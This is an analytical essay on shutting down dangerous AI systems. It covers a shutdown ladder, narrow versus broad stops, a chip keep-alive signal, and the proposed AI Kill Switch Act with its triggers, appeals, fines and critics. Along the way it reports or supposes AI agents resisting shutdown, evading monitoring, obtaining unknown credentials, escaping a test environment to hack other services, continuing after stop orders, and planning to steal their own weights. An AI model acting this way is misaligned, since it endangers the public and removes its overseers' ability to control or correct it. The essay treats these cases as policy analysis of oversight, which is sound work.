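Testing each rung separately would barely reveal the danger. Averaged over all incidents, a rung fails 23.5 per cent of the time instead of 20, and multiplying six such rates together, as if the failures were independent, gives about a 1 in 6,000 chance that all six fail. A fire or bad component can also disable two receivers on a rocket, but it doesn't deliberately target the third, as an AI resisting shutdown might.

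These figures are invented, and the evidence behind the worry is uneven. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and cases in which agents have obtained credentials their operators did not know about. Both kinds of evidence concern the lowest two rungs. Claims about how well a system could deceive a utility, a court and several network companies at once are much more speculative.

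### Narrow stops and broad ones

The Brown ladder arranges stops by how far people have to escalate. Feldgoise and colleagues instead arrange them by the part of the technology each stop acts on, from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level allows both narrow and broad stops. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and somebody in a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

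The appropriate stop depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that person's account or address and leave everyone else connected. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad stops, coordinated between companies. Broad stops do more harm to people who have nothing to do with the incident.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Access to Fable 5 had returned worldwide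 by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The order targeted one group of users, but it stopped service for everyone because Anthropic had no way to carry out a narrower shutdown. The shutdown took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to comply.

The threshold for destroying a doubtful rocket, L / (L + H), also explains why a narrow stop is worth having. Here L is the loss from a mistaken stop and H the harm from a missed one. Suppose the harm would be $100 million. If suspending one account by mistake costs $10,000, suspension makes sense once the chance of danger passes

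10,000 / (10,000 + 100,000,000) ≈ 0.01 per cent

If shutting down the whole model by mistake costs its owner and users $100 million, the threshold is 50 per cent. A company that could only shut down the whole model would have to wait until it was fairly sure, while one that could also suspend the account could do so on a faint suspicion and keep investigating. This assumes that the account is the source of the trouble.

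### A keep-alive signal for every chip

A shutdown command has to reach the machine, so it fails when nobody knows where the machine is. The keep-alive signal that Nitzberg suggested to Hall would avoid this problem. Each data centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running, so even a chip in an unknown building would stop if the messages ceased.

The signal would make it easier to stop chips, but the authorities would still have to work out which ones the dangerous system is using. If they knew, they could withhold the signal from those chips alone. Otherwise they would have to stop every chip that might be running the system, which would also interrupt the work of hospitals, banks and other users on the same hardware. The signal would have no effect on chips made without the feature.

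Reliability would be another problem. Suppose each chip misses one message in a million because of ordinary network faults. A job running on 100,000 chips would lose

100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 chips a minute

or one every ten minutes. If each chip waited for five missed messages in a row, almost all of these losses would disappear, as long as the faults were independent. A stop would then take up to five minutes. But a failure at the sender would affect all the chips together, so a long enough outage in one office could halt data centres everywhere. An enemy might try to cause one deliberately, which is much the same worry that keeps destruct systems off nuclear missiles. Several independent senders would help with accidents, though each would also be able to keep a dangerous system running.

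### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to do so.

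The bill would cover a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that includes one, and offers the system to others, for example as an online service. The company must also, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if developing it used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

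The bill would require covered companies to maintain the ability to (1) stop inference, (2) cut off users' access, (3) suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and (4) shut the system down. It doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference and cutting off access. The rules requiring these abilities would be due within 90 days and the voluntary standards on how to shut down a system within 180, so companies might have to build a way to shut down their systems before the government publishes its advice on how to do so.

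The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This part of the bill would probably do the most to reduce collateral damage. Anthropic's customers in June would have been much better off if they had been switched automatically to an older model instead of losing service.

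### Systems the bill would miss

The bill suits the easy case, where a large company runs its own model on servers it controls, but it fits the Brown example badly. The medium-sized company in that example would probably earn less than $500 million from its agent, so the rules would not apply to it. The developer might be covered, but could not stop an agent running on somebody else's hardware. Emergency orders go only to covered companies, so the bill would give the Secretary no new power over data centre operators, network companies or utilities, which control the upper half of the ladder.

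Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would stop it. This criticism is a little harsh on this bill, which requires working equipment and inspections to confirm that an order has taken effect, but it is fair for any system that has left its developer's control.

The bill also leaves a gap for unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a structured test, while the bill covers systems on offer to others and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. The sponsors' press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as addressing the problems that this incident caused. Lawyers could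 argue that a breach stops being part of a test once it reaches another company's computers, but the bill's text does not settle this.

The revenue condition may also exclude the newest models, which are usually the ones people understand least. If "such technology" means one model, a model released in March has no revenue from the previous calendar year, and its developer would not be covered for it until the following January at the earliest. If the term means a company's AI systems more broadly, revenue from its earlier models would count. The Secretary could settle the question when updating the definitions.

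### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
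- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control occurs, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

Only one of these triggers requires any harm. This allows the government to act before a disaster, but it also makes the triggers very broad. Suppose a company's customers tell a million agents a day to stop, and 0.3 per cent carry on, a rate some models have shown in tests. If each case counted as interference with a shutdown instruction, the company would have to report 3,000 incidents a day. The Secretary would presumably read the clause more narrowly, since nobody could investigate that many, but the bill leaves much to the Secretary's judgement.

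Under the bill, companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong, but far too long for an emergency stop. Companies could report sooner, and the Secretary might hear of an incident some other way, but a company that wanted to avoid an order could lawfully stay silent for two weeks while its system kept running.

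### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto it. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could require the use of any of the four abilities, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The bill sets no deadline for completing the stop, so the order would have to set one.

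The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as it practically could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. An order would therefore stop a model without destroying it, and somebody could still steal or misuse the weights.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The request to the Secretary would not suspend the order, so a company that petitioned immediately after a mistaken shutdown could lose five days of business before it received an answer, and the bill provides no compensation.

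Fines could reach $2 million for each day a company violated the rules, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. For a larger company the comparison changes. The maximum fine over a whole year is

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

so a company that earned more than this from a model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for keeping it on. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. For the richest companies that is probably the stronger threat, but it brings back the delay that Colgan and colleagues expect from the courts.

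At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it does not pass by then, a member will have to introduce it again.

Feldgoise and colleagues point to other proposals, in bills in both houses of Congress and in an executive order of 18 September 2026, in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sought to advance the creation of a kill switch. Whether state rules on AI survive depends partly on Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states, as introduced, from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lieu wants federal standards to be a minimum that states may exceed.

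### Who should hold the switch

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what the switch turns off and what would justify using it. Lieu and Moran's bill clearly answers only the first question, by putting the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge. What the switch turns off depends on what the Secretary considers proportionate, and the triggers are broad enough to justify an order in a great many situations.

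A government might abuse this discretion by shutting down a company's model, or threatening to, for political reasons. The bill would let the Secretary identify individual users whom companies must be able to suspend, on grounds that include a risk of breaking the service's own terms. Companies would have to suspend these users only if an emergency order required it, but a company with a large government contract might do so without one. The official who issued an order would also be the one to reconsider it.

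Supporters can reply that the government already has this power and has used it with fewer safeguards. The June order against Anthropic rested on export control law, and the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) appeared. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues more broadly that the United States has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. Lieu and Moran's bill would at least add defined triggers, a way to appeal and a report to Congress.

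This is a good argument that the government could stop a model without a kill switch law. It is a less convincing argument that the bill would restrain the government, because the bill would amend only the Homeland Security Act. A government that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still use its export powers.

Critics also fear that the switch itself could cause harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) compares the scenarios behind the bill to science fiction and predicts that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. This could happen if someone stole or misused the switch, especially if power grids or hospitals had come to depend on the model. The danger depends a good deal on the design. Under the bill, each company would keep its own controls and obey a legal order, so an attacker would have no single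 device to capture. A keep-alive signal sent to every chip would be much more exposed to attack. The bill would also require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

Other critics doubt that a switch would achieve much. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, warns that unpredictable agents won't be so simple to fix. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that it is "reductive" to describe such a web of connected technologies as having one switch. But Anthropic's shutdown in June came close to being a single switch for a leading model on its developer's own servers.

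Vermeer doubts that companies would use even a working switch. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, If Anyone Builds It's supplement to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, companies found reasons to dismiss each case in which they saw a model planning to steal its own weights. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July breach, which is evidence that a company will sometimes stop work at its own expense, but by then OpenAI had already had a very public failure.

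Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, thinks incentives can instead favour off-switches. He argues in Rep. Ted Lieu's press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. That may well persuade companies to install a switch, but it gives them less reason to use it, since customers who buy a service for critical work want it to stay on as well as be safe. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that kill switches depend on companies deciding in advance how to respond when something goes wrong. The bill's graduated responses could force companies to make some of those decisions before an emergency, but only if the Secretary requires such responses.
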